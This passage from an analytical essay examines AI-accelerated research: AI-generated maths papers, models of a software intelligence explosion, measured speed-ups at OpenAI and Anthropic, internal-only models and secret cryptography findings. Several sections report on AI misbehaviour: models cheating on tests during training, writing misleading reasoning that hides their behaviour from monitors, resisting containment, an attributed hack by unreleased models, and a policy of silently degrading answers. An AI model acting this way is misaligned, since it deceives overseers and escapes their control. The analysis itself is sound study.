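This study compares scientists who chose to use AI with those who didn't, and the first group may have been more productive anyway. It also covers decades of papers, most of which used older and more specialised tools than today's agents. General-purpose models may have the opposite effect. OpenAI's October papers covered most areas of mathematics, and Chesterman and Loy point out that language models can help researchers read work from fields they have no training in. They also warn that, in the longer term, training new models on the output of old ones may shrink the range of ideas in the models, which would affect every scientist who relies on them.

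### Access, credit and the choice of problems

Mathematicians could not use the model behind the October papers because OpenAI had not released it. Cost was not the obstacle, since many departments could find $1,000 for an important problem. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that researchers objected to the model being withheld. OpenAI also published its prompts for only ten of the proofs, so outsiders got the theorems but learned little about how to produce more.

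Slightly weaker models are available to anyone with a subscription, and doing mathematics with them takes less expertise than it used to. Anderson (2026), in *Mathematics in the Dark Forest*, describes pasting an open problem into a public model, adding some encouragement and waiting an hour or two. This gives a student in a poor country a chance at problems that once took years of specialist training. It also weakens the incentive to share questions. Anderson calls a list of open problems "a bullseye painted on your field", and a mathematician who expects strangers to solve a conjecture overnight may decide not to publish it.

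Credit is harder to assign when a model has learned from the work of thousands of people. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), Roman Sauer recognised a favourite technique, and two papers that had developed it, in OpenAI's solutions to two very different problems. Sauer called the solutions deeply creative. Prizes are also harder to award. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the Riemann hypothesis long before AI could prove theorems, and AIAIAI.FYI's *Math* reports that the institute has not decided who should receive the money.

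The power to choose problems may matter more than credit in the long run. OpenAI selected the 4,000 problems in its October run, and a company that wants publicity has reason to prefer famous ones. Tao (2026) argued that AI companies are using up the supply of good open problems. There are infinitely many unsolved problems, but solving most of them, such as finding some remote digit of pi, would teach nobody anything.

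### The Fields medallists' declaration

On 11 September 2026, Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accepted that AI can solve major problems, but objected that companies treat solutions as the goal, while mathematicians have valued them as signs of understanding. In the past, whoever solved a famous problem had usually found a new idea, which other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying until students could learn it from a textbook. This process doesn't happen if a company rushes out hundreds of solutions with poor explanations and missing citations. The declaration also said that mathematicians train students by giving them suitable problems, and warned that ideas are lost if nobody learns to use them. It had more than 7,000 signatures within a week.

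Timothy Nguyen, a researcher at Google DeepMind, replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that the standard of understanding has changed before. For instance, the human proof of the classification of finite simple groups runs to thousands of pages, and no one person can fully absorb it. Nguyen expects groups of mathematicians to study AI proofs in the same way. András Juhász, a mathematician at Oxford, argued in Proofs and Prompts' *AI and Mathematics* (2026) that the aim should be to enlarge public knowledge, whoever makes the discoveries, and that it makes no sense to preserve unsolved problems just to keep a familiar way of working.

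OpenAI bases its own case on having published its results. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, the company says it consulted an independent group of mathematicians about how to release the October results. It put them in a public repository, with procedures for corrections and citations, and promised better exposition in future. Its advisers described the release as "the beginning, not the completion", according to *OpenAI maths release* (Constantin, 2026).

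Both sides have a point, but they mostly answer different questions. A published theorem is what economists call a public good, because one person's use leaves no less for anyone else and nobody can charge for it. The medallists don't deny this, but they doubt that people will understand the theorems well enough to benefit from them. Aaronson knew of no direct practical use for any of the October results, but expected some uses to follow once mathematicians had absorbed the new ideas. If only AI systems can absorb hundreds of papers at that speed, the companies with the best systems may find the uses first, even though the papers are free.

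### When a discovery benefits only its owner

Mathematics is a misleading guide to who will benefit from AI discoveries in other fields. A company can't patent a theorem, and a secret proof brings it no fame, so it has good reason to publish. But a company that identifies a drug target, a molecule in the body on which a medicine might act, gains a head start by keeping it secret until it has a drug to patent. The patent then keeps competitors out for years. Better methods for training AI are also worth more when rivals don't know them. Security research falls in between, because a fix protects everyone who installs it, but an undisclosed flaw is useful to whoever knows about it. AI companies have already restricted access to some of their findings in cryptography.

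Discoveries can therefore come from a few organizations while many people benefit, or the other way around. OpenAI's theorems came from one company and are free to everyone. In medicine, thousands of small laboratories could use public models to find drug targets that only a few large companies could afford to test. When ideas are plentiful and trials are scarce, those who can run trials have more bargaining power. Pharmaceutical companies, hospitals and governments would then keep much of the benefit, and AI companies would find it harder to turn faster research into dominance.

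A frontier company could avoid this by paying for the trials itself. The rent that Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceXAI for data centres, up to $15 billion a year, would cover the development of five or six drugs at $2.6 billion each. But money would not make patients respond to a treatment faster, and the company would still need regulators' approval before selling a drug.

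## Whether a lead in AI research grows by itself

If a lead can grow by itself in any field, it should be able to in AI research. AI companies run experiments on chips they already own or rent, without having to recruit patients or wait for a regulator, and a successful experiment improves the kind of system that helped plan it. But a lead will grow by itself only if each round of improvement makes the next one come sooner and rivals cannot copy the results as fast as the leader produces them.

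### A growth equation for software

Economists have a standard equation for research that gets harder as it goes on. Applied to AI software, it is:

growth rate of A = θ · L^λ · A^(−β)

A is the level of software, or how much useful thinking a fixed set of chips can produce. It doubles when the same chips can run twice as many equally able copies of a model, or when the copies improve by an equivalent amount. L is research effort, and θ is a constant that sets the overall pace. The exponent λ measures how much additional effort speeds up progress. At λ = 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast, while at λ = 0.5 so much of their work overlaps that doubling the pace takes four times as many researchers. The exponent β measures how quickly the easy ideas run out. At β = 1, each doubling of A halves the growth produced by a given amount of effort.

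While people do the research, L grows only as fast as companies can hire. Once AI does all of it, on a fixed stock of chips, L rises in proportion to A, because better software means more or better copies. Substituting A for L makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β). Growth therefore accelerates if λ is larger than β, meaning r = λ/β is above 1. If r is exactly 1, growth is exponential. If r is below 1, growth slows down, which people in this debate call a fizzle.

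Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) gives an example in which one AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, the software is efficient enough for the same chips to run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18, two researchers need three months for the first and four researchers need four and a half months for the second, so progress is slowing. If those doublings instead take 3 papers and 4.5 papers, they last 1.5 months and about 1.1 months, so progress is speeding up. If that pattern continued, the number of researchers would mathematically reach infinity eight months after the start. Improvements get harder to find in both cases, but progress slows only when the difficulty grows faster than the workforce.

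### What past research suggests about r

Researchers can estimate r before research is automated, because r is also the number of times software performance doubles when total research effort doubles. For algorithms in general, the median improvement on large problems was about 28% a year over several decades. The number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7% a year. Dividing the first rate by the second gives an r of around 4, though counting graduates is a very crude way to measure effort.

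Epoch AI made more careful estimates for fields closer to AI. Its central figure for computer vision was 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.8 to 2.4. The others were 0.8 for chess programs, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.6 for reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles. Four of the five are above 1, but the range for computer vision, the most relevant of them, extends below 1. None of the estimates covers language models.

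Forethought then raised its best guess to between 1 and 4, because efficiency figures leave out gains from better prompts and tools and from entirely new abilities. It then lowered the guess to between 0.5 and 2 to allow for a fixed stock of chips. Both adjustments are based on judgement, and they are as large as the differences they are supposed to settle. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) cites a similar estimate by Davidson and Houlden, 1.2 with a range of 0.4 to 3.6, and puts the chance that the software loop accelerates at about 50%. MacAskill and Moorhouse also gave roughly even odds, but they work at Forethought, so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

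Software could still improve dramatically even if progress eventually fizzles out. If the first doubling after full automation takes a month and r is 0.7, each later doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but software still improves about 30-fold in a little under a year. If r is 3, the next doublings take 19 days, 12 days and just under 8 days. In either case r must eventually fall towards zero, because there is a limit to how efficiently software can use a given chip. Forethought guesses, with very wide uncertainty, that this limit is about a trillionfold above the software of the first human-level systems.

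### Experiments need chips

The main objection to a software explosion is that the historical data come from years when compute was growing very fast. Testing a new training method takes compute, because researchers have to train models with it. Some of the progress that these estimates credit to researchers may therefore have come from the growing supply of chips, and would end if that supply stopped growing.

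A constant-elasticity production function makes the objection precise. It replaces plain effort in the growth equation with R, a mixture of labour L and experiment compute C:

R = (½ · C^ρ + ½ · L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The equal weights of ½ are for illustration. ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), which measures how easily labour can replace compute. If σ is 1, the formula becomes the Cobb-Douglas form, the square root of C times L, and adding labour can raise R without limit. If σ is below 1, fixed compute puts an upper limit on R. With σ at 0.5, for example, ρ is −1 and R = 2/(1/C + 1/L). If C stays at 1, R stays below 2 however large L becomes.

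| Research labour, with compute fixed | R at σ = 0.5 | R at σ = 0.8 | R at σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 5.3 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 8.3 | 32 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 16 | Unlimited |

The table also shows why this debate is hard to settle with data. A tenfold increase in labour gives 2.7 in one column and 3.2 in the next, a difference that noise would hide in any real measurement, even though one column levels off at 16 and the other grows without limit.

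Much depends on what C counts. If it counts experiments, better software raises it even on fixed chips, because a more efficient training method reduces the compute each experiment needs. C and L would then grow together, and the ceiling would keep rising. But companies tend to use efficiency gains to train more capable models. If an experiment is informative only when it uses nearly as much compute as a real training run, the same chips will allow the same number of informative experiments next year as this year, however much the software improves.

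Forethought gives several reasons to expect small experiments to be enough. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute. Plentiful AI labour could also catch bugs before a run starts, stop hopeless runs early and concentrate on methods that need little training, such as better prompts and tools. But Forethought also concedes that each new generation of hardware let researchers try algorithms at a scale where nobody had worked before. The first improvements at each new scale were presumably easy to find, and researchers with a fixed stock of chips would have no new scales to try.

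### If software alone is not enough

Chips stay fixed only for a while, since AI could help design better ones and robots could eventually build the factories that make them. Forethought distinguishes three kinds of intelligence explosion by how much of this process has to be part of the feedback loop before progress accelerates. The odds in the table exclude regulation, conflict and other human obstacles, and Forethought calls its numbers very rough.

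| Kind | Work that AI takes over | Slowest step | Chance of acceleration | Room to grow before physical limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | AI research | Training a new model (about 3 months) | about 50% | 10¹²-fold |
| AI-technology | AI research and chip design | Refitting factories and making new chips (many months) | about 75% | 10¹⁸-fold |
| Full-stack | All of this, plus building and running chip factories | Building factories (years) | about 90% | 10²³-fold |

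The three kinds of explosion would distribute power differently. A software explosion would favour whoever owns the AI chips and the best algorithms, most likely a few American companies. If better chips were needed, firms in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands would have to take part and could bargain for a share. A full-stack explosion would need heavy industry and large-scale construction, which would bring in countries such as China and the Gulf states. The software explosion would concentrate capability most and be the fastest, but it is the least likely to accelerate.

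Forethought also describes a mixed case, in which software improves about a thousandfold in a burst and then slows until new chips arrive. This could be almost as serious for concentration as a sustained explosion if the leader did something irreversible during the burst. Otherwise, its rivals would have years to catch up.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic have measured

By November 2026, direct evidence had come from inside two companies. OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed without human help 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. According to EconoTimes, agents succeeded in 79% of attempts to monitor training runs for problems, but in only 25% of attempts to write code for running and serving models. OpenAI cautioned that researchers may have changed what they delegate. The figures understate the agents' improvement if researchers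 now hand over harder tasks, and overstate it if researchers have learned which tasks to avoid delegating.

Use of the agents is growing faster than their success rate. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 worth a day in October, 62% more than in September, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth. These figures measure inputs to research, and some of the increase comes from switching to more expensive models. OpenAI also reported that experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, but its available compute had also grown a lot. It described compute as a "gating factor" that may matter more as other bottlenecks shrink.

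The most detailed outside assessment is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic. They compared models on an index that combines many benchmarks and found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR guessed that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain it, and it saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent more acceleration over the next year (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

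This is strong evidence that the loop in premise 2 has started, but much weaker evidence about its size. Other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which tend to be the easiest to improve on. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check why METR gave AI so much of the credit.

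### How much faster must the researchers be?

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling overall progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Suppose that growth in training compute and better software each used to contribute one unit of progress. If compute still contributes one, software must contribute three to double the total from two units to four. Allowing for other shares, and for the part of the acceleration that has nothing to do with AI, Cotra uses a software speed-up of two to three times. On the Cobb-Douglas form, the labour speed-up is the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra raises the rough estimate to about ten because several months of faster progress have also used up easy ideas sooner than usual.

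Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times, which is close. Other estimates are far lower. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (April 2026) calls it very unlikely that Anthropic's models let staff work as if they were four times as fast at everything, including meetings. In July, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, applied several standard production functions to Anthropic's report that each contributor was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Every function gave a speed-up of more than two times. This assumes that a line of code is worth as much as it used to be, and some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion.

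A survey at OpenAI suggests an even lower figure. The median researcher there would give up 40% of the team's headcount to keep coding agents. If 60% of the team with agents is as good as the whole team without them, the agents make each person only about 1.7 times as productive. The question was hypothetical, and people may be reluctant to trade away their colleagues. OpenAI's agents may also help less than Anthropic's. Still, it is hard to see how one method can give a factor of ten and another a factor of 1.7 for companies whose models score about the same.

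These figures also bear on the compute objection. If research at Anthropic now improves software two to three times as fast as before, the σ = 0.5 column in the table above is probably too low, because it caps the speedup at 2 however much labour is added. But METR's estimate falls from 1.9 to 1.4 when it includes models from other developers. At 1.4, with 80% of the gain due to AI, software would need to improve only about 1.6 times as fast, which is within that cap. Anthropic's stock of chips was also growing throughout, so nobody has yet observed what happens when labour multiplies while compute stays fixed.

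### When might AI do all of the research?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, tries to predict when a "superhuman AI researcher" will arrive, meaning the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers working without AI. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that real progress was about 65% as fast as in the scenario, and they later raised the figure to 75%. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had shortened only slightly.

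METR's report changed this within a week. In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of 1.7, five months earlier than in the scenario. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4% chance by November. They all now expect the superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down, and they see a 35–65% chance that AI will be better than top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

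They reached similar dates by several methods. Extending the recent trend in "research taste", the ability to choose good experiments, gives July or September 2027. Extending the speed-up that staff report gives mid-2028. Their full model, restricted to runs that match METR's result, gives February 2027. Most of these methods use METR's estimate or Anthropic's own data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. If the true acceleration is nearer 1.3, which METR said would not surprise it, several of the dates would become later together. However, the group's earlier forecasts predicted slower progress than occurred, so erring toward later dates is not obviously safer.

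OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion that produces AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation. He has long argued that compute and data limit progress as much as thinking does, a broader form of the compute objection. Part of the disagreement is about what to forecast. A company could automate its own research many years before machines can do every job, and the software loop requires only automated research.

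### Two companies, three months apart

Even if all this makes progress accelerate, the leader won't necessarily pull away. Suppose one company reaches each level three months after the leader. If growth is exponential, software improves by the same factor in every three-month period, so the ratio between the two companies' software stays constant. If software doubles every six months, the leader's will always be about 1.4 times as good as the follower's.

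Accelerating growth gives a different result. Take the curve

A = 1/(T − t)

where t is the date and T is the date at which the formula gives infinity. A follower three months behind is at 1/(T − t + 3), so the leader's software is (T − t + 3)/(T − t) times as good. Twelve months before T, that is 15/12, or 1.25. Three months before T it is 6/3, or 2, and one month before T it is 4. The lead time was three months throughout, and neither company did anything to increase it.

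How fast the ratio grows depends on r. This curve assumes that ideas do not get harder to find at all. With λ = 1 and r = 2, the growth equation gives the curve 1/(T − t)², and the three ratios become about 1.6, 4 and 16, but T is twice as far away for the same initial growth rate. In a fizzle, the ratio shrinks. If r is 0.5, for example, software improves linearly, and a leader with a three-month lead has software twice as good as the follower's after six months, 1.33 times as good after a year and 1.14 times as good after two. The same threshold therefore determines whether progress accelerates and whether a fixed lead time gives a growing advantage.

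No real company will reach T, because finite chips can't do infinite work and r would fall as software neared its physical limits. Training time would probably slow growth much sooner. On the first curve, each doubling takes half of the time that remains before T. Six months before T, the next doubling takes three months, about as long as training a new frontier model takes now, and the leader's software is only 1.5 times as good as the follower's. After that, software would have to double faster than a company can train models to stay on the curve.

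Forethought replies that training runs can get shorter. If algorithms became 30 times as efficient, a company could cut a two-month run to about 20 days and still have a tenfold gain left for a more powerful model. Smaller upgrades may not need a full training run. This would let the curve continue longer, although each generation would give up some of its improvement to save time.

Real companies also have different amounts of compute. If AI does the research, L depends on the number of chips as well as on A. At λ = 1, a follower with 50% more chips than the leader would improve 50% faster from the same level and could overtake it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had about 50% more compute than Anthropic at the end of 2025. The loop therefore helps companies with many chips at least as much as it helps the current leader.

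In METR's data, Anthropic's own trend sped up 1.9-fold, while the trend for all developers sped up 1.4-fold. This could mean that Anthropic is already pulling ahead, but Bot Mutiny notes that METR offered two other explanations, neither of which would mean that its lead is growing. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their recorded scores, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are.

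### How followers catch up

Copying limits lead time. If every important idea reaches the follower within three months, the follower can't fall much further behind than that, plus the time it needs to train a model with the idea. But even if the delay stays constant, the gap in software widens when progress accelerates. If software improves along the curve 1/(T − t), keeping the leader's software at 1.25 times the follower's would require cutting the delay from three months to about three weeks when T is three months away, and to one week when T is one month away. Copying would have to speed up as much as research does, and AI agents can help with this too, for example by reproducing a rival's published method overnight.

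Published research is the oldest route by which followers learn from a leader. Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind nearly all of today's language models, in a 2017 paper, and OpenAI built its first GPT model on it the following year. A follower that reads such a paper gets the idea and also learns which approach works, so it can skip the failed experiments. Companies are now more careful about what they disclose. Anthropic told METR that its redactions aimed at "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic evidently believes that its methods would be useful to rivals and that the rivals don't already have all of them.

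In distillation, a follower sends a very large number of questions to the leader's model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. This costs far less than discovering how to get such answers independently. But a distilled model seldom becomes much better than the one it learned from, and the answers don't reveal how the leader will train its next model. Distillation therefore does more to help followers use existing capabilities than to help them build new ones. It also works only on models that outsiders can query.

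Researchers who change jobs take that missing knowledge with them. In California, where most American frontier companies are based, nearly all noncompete agreements are unenforceable. A few people who remember what worked can save a trailing company months of experiments. Hiring them may help less as AI does more of the research, because a scientist who leaves can't take the thousands of copies of an unreleased model that did the work, and may not fully understand the improvements those copies found.

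Open-weight models have stayed only a few months behind the best public ones through two years of rapid progress, which suggests that imitation by all these routes has kept up so far. But people did most of the research for most of that time, so the lag can't show how fast followers would copy a company whose research was mainly automated.

Theft could close a gap at once. Lifland and colleagues think that if a company built a superhuman AI researcher soon, China could probably steal the recipe for training it, and perhaps the weights too. A thief with only the recipe would still need the chips and months of training, whereas stolen weights could be used immediately. But a thief with a tenth as many chips could run only a tenth as many copies. Its software would then improve a tenth as fast as the victim's if λ = 1, and about a third as fast if λ = 0.5, so the gap would start to reopen straight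 away.

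## When companies keep their strongest models to themselves

Rivals can't distill a model that its developer never releases, and most other ways of learning from a competitor's product don't work on it either. Premise 4, that the leader can keep the gains to itself, therefore depends heavily on what the leader chooses to release.

### The gap between internal and public models

The internal-public gap is the difference between a company's best internal model and its best public one on a given date. Some gap is normal, because companies test a model before they sell it. OpenAI published Astra's mathematical results in August 2026 and was selling the model by October. Even a two-month gap changes estimates of how far behind everyone else is. The best open-weight model's 93-day lag is measured from the public release of closed models with the same score. If the companies that built those closed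 models had already been using them for two months before release, the real lag was about five months.

The gap can widen when a model becomes worth more as a researcher than as a product. Suppose an hour of the model's work adds $100 to the value of its owner's research. The owner loses by selling that hour for $20 but gains by selling it for $150, so a shortage of chips is a reason to charge a high price rather than to keep the model secret. A better reason for secrecy is that rivals could use a public model too, and they may train their own models on its outputs or use it for their own AI research. A company has little reason to hide a model that makes research 5% faster, but it might hide one that makes research three times as fast.

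Companies also have commercial reasons to release their strongest models. Revenue pays for chips, and a company that holds back its best model may lose customers to a rival that doesn't. The Next Web's *OpenAI and Anthropic keep warning about AI risks, then releasing bigger models* describes two weeks in June 2026 in which both companies warned that AI was advancing faster than regulation, released their most powerful models yet, and filed confidentially to go public. This commercial pressure would be much weaker if all the leading companies held back together.

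A company may also decide that a model is too dangerous to release. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was slowing the release of Astra over potentially critical cybersecurity risks. The same month, Anthropic disclosed an unreleased "Model 2" in a risk report. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026), staff used it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data. Anthropic called it one of many exploratory versions that it never meant to sell. Model 2 was noticeably better at many internal tasks, but the improvement was smaller than the one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year. The gap between Anthropic's internal and released models in August therefore seems to have been real but modest.

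### The argument of *AI Behind Closed Doors*

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, argued in its April 2025 report *AI Behind Closed Doors* that this gap is cause for concern. Research talent is among an AI company's scarcest and most valuable resources, so a company that can automate it has a strong reason to use each new system on its own research first, especially if it expects the winner of the race to take everything. The most advanced systems would then exist first, and perhaps only, inside companies, "sheltered from external oversight and competitors' eyes".

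Apollo saw two dangers in this. A misaligned system, meaning one with goals its developers did not intend, could influence the design of its successors until people lost control of them. Or the system could work as intended and give its owners enormous power without anyone outside noticing. Outsiders can normally see a company expand because it has to hire people, win customers or launch products, but a company that runs more copies of an unreleased model needn't do any of these things. Apollo found that there appeared to be no rules for internal deployment, and warned that the time to write them was running out as the incentives for secrecy grew.

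This argument has held up fairly well, though "undetected" is probably too strong. Outsiders can count data centres and estimate how many chips a company uses. They can't see what the chips are doing, but employees can, and some talk to reporters.

### What staff said in November 2026

On 24 November, the news site Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources. The sources said that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed anyone could release these models safely. They also said the models had been difficult and sometimes impossible to contain or control in internal tests.

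The sources described two technical problems. During reinforcement learning, more capable models get better at passing tests by cheating. Researchers have relied on reading a model's written reasoning to catch bad behaviour, but the most advanced models write down less of their reasoning, and some write a misleading version. Staff were debating whether to keep future frontier models internal, and some wanted to stop training new ones. Another option was to keep the strongest models internal and sell narrower products for fields such as science and business.

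An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility also covers training and its own use of models. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back even if doing so had downsides, and that it had delayed pre-training of a recent model to allow for more security.

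Anonymous sources are weak evidence of the gap's size, since worried employees are the most likely to contact a reporter and Mills gives no measurement. But the proof of the Riemann hypothesis came from an internal Claude model, which is public evidence that at least one unreleased model was extraordinarily capable.

Anthropic's reply also points to a flaw in the internal-only option. Keeping a model inside the company helps a great deal against misuse by criminals, but much less if the model itself may deceive its developers, because it still works on their code and perhaps on its own successor. Mills attributes a hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, to unreleased AI models. Preparations for such escapes look weak. ZURB's *anthropic left opus 46 live after it produced banned content* reports that Guidelight AI Standards graded five companies' published containment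 plans and gave the best of them, OpenAI's, three out of five.

### The cryptography case

The hardest case so far concerns discoveries about encryption that unreleased models helped to make. Most encryption on the internet depends on calculations that are easy to do and very hard to reverse. A computer can multiply two large prime numbers almost instantly, but recovering them from the product would take far too long by any published method. RSA relies on this difficulty, and elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a similar problem. A large enough quantum computer could solve both problems, so governments and companies are slowly moving to post-quantum cryptography, which uses different mathematics. A shortcut that worked on ordinary computers would make the old systems unsafe much sooner.

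In July 2026, Anthropic published its early findings in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and a new attack on a simplified version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thought there could hardly be a better time for AI to get good at finding such weaknesses, since the world was still choosing its new cryptographic standards.

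Later findings did affect systems in use, and the companies kept the details private. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the US National Security Agency (NSA) that they were making much faster progress than expected on the mathematics relevant to encryption. They had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough compute. The Trump administration asked them to pause the work, partly because it feared China would steal it, and it is unclear whether all of them did. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that the agency also wanted any further research to be done by a small team in close contact with it. According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the NSA pushed back on these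 reports on 8 December, so the request itself is in dispute.

On 2 December, the *Joint Statement from ONCD, NSA, and CISA on Recent Advances* announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptography in use but posed no "immediate and widespread threat". The NSA told operators of classified systems to speed up their move to post-quantum encryption. Three days later, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the underlying mathematics while testing unreleased models. The companies had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

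The two companies did not announce a pause. They said they were adding safeguards to stop their commercial and internal models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They also plan to finish moving their own systems to the new standards in the first half of 2027, years ahead of schedule. Other organisations have to set their priorities without knowing what the two companies know. The new safeguards may also hinder independent cryptographers who want to use the same models to check old systems for weaknesses.

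Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, objected to slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) supported coordination with governments and careful disclosure of dangerous results. But it argued that people trust encryption because experts have tried for decades to break it, and that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser has a commercial interest, since she co-founded a company that sells encryption products. Anthropic and OpenAI, which cited her article in their statement, also had an interest in an argument that let them continue the research.

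The case supports her point about containment. Two companies independently found weaknesses within a few months, and a third reported progress, so a fourth could probably find them too. If the gap between companies' internal and public models adds a few months to open-weight models' lag in cybersecurity, secrecy may protect these findings for about a year. The protection could last longer, because a model that reaches the same score on a security test might not make the same discovery, and attackers might lack the compute. But replacing encryption across the internet will probably take several years.

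### Who should hold a dangerous finding?

Security researchers who find a flaw in a program usually give its maker about 90 days to fix it, then publish. This works badly for a weakness in the mathematics behind encryption, because thousands of organisations must replace the affected systems and no single company can send out a patch. Publishing the weakness immediately would give attackers a long head start, but keeping it secret permanently would leave users relying on encryption that a few people know to be weak. Anyone who has recorded encrypted messages can also decrypt them once a practical attack appears.

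Leaving the decision to the company that made the discovery gives great power to people who answer mainly to shareholders. The NSA has the expertise to judge an attack, but it also gathers intelligence by breaking codes, so it may want to keep one for itself. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) points out that only people with access to classified information can say whether the agency already knew of these weaknesses. The government has a procedure for deciding whether to disclose security flaws, but Soghoian thinks it favours secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on mathematics. He wants people outside the intelligence agencies to take part in such decisions.

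Partial secrecy has already done harm. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets the civilian standards, named no algorithms in its statement of 3 December, so outside experts had to guess which ones were affected. The head of the internet company Cloudflare advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were, while a former NSA official said people were reading too much into the warnings. Soghoian fears that panic will lead to a rushed replacement that causes outages.

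A better arrangement would probably give the decision to a standards body such as NIST and a panel of independent cryptographers, including some from other countries. The company would have to report its finding to them. They would immediately announce which systems to replace, and would set a date for publishing the attack itself. The NSA could advise them but not overrule them. Only a few people would know the details at first, but the people choosing the date would have little to gain from keeping the secret.

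### Less misuse, more concentration

Unreleased models present a similar dilemma on a larger scale. When a company denies a group of people access to a model, they can't misuse it, but they also can't benefit from it or use it to compete.

The safety case for restriction is that fewer malicious people can use the model and defenders get more time to prepare. Suppose one user in a million would use a model to attack a hospital. A billion users would include about a thousand such people, while 10,000 vetted specialists would probably include none. If defenders get a powerful model first, they can also find and fix flaws before attackers have anything as good. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports that more than 100 companies warned in August that there were only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on hospitals, water plants and other infrastructure.

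In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a computer scientist who co-founded the software company Databricks, accepts that advanced AI could enable cyberattacks and biological weapons but rejects centralised access as the remedy. He argues that a handful of companies are starting to decide who may work at the frontier and what research they may do. His example is an Anthropic policy under which a model could silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing AI systems. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects that the company thought the decision was its to make. He also argues that safety comes from correcting errors, as in medicine and aviation, and that more people find more errors.

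The argument about errors is strong when the danger is a defect in the model, but weaker when the danger is something the model does well. If a model deceives its users, outside researchers may find out how, and the developer can then try to fix it. If a model is good at breaking into hospitals' computer systems, giving more people access to it makes hospitals safer only if defenders can fix weaknesses faster than attackers exploit them.

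Konwinski proposes a research commons rather than unconditional openness. Scientists from many institutions would share frontier-scale compute and access to the best models, though he concedes that the commons would not match the largest companies' budgets. Somebody would still have to decide who could join, so the commons would move control over access to a different body, which could be a large improvement. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also recommends that many parties, within and across countries, keep their access to frontier AI to protect against extreme concentration.

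### Between release and secrecy

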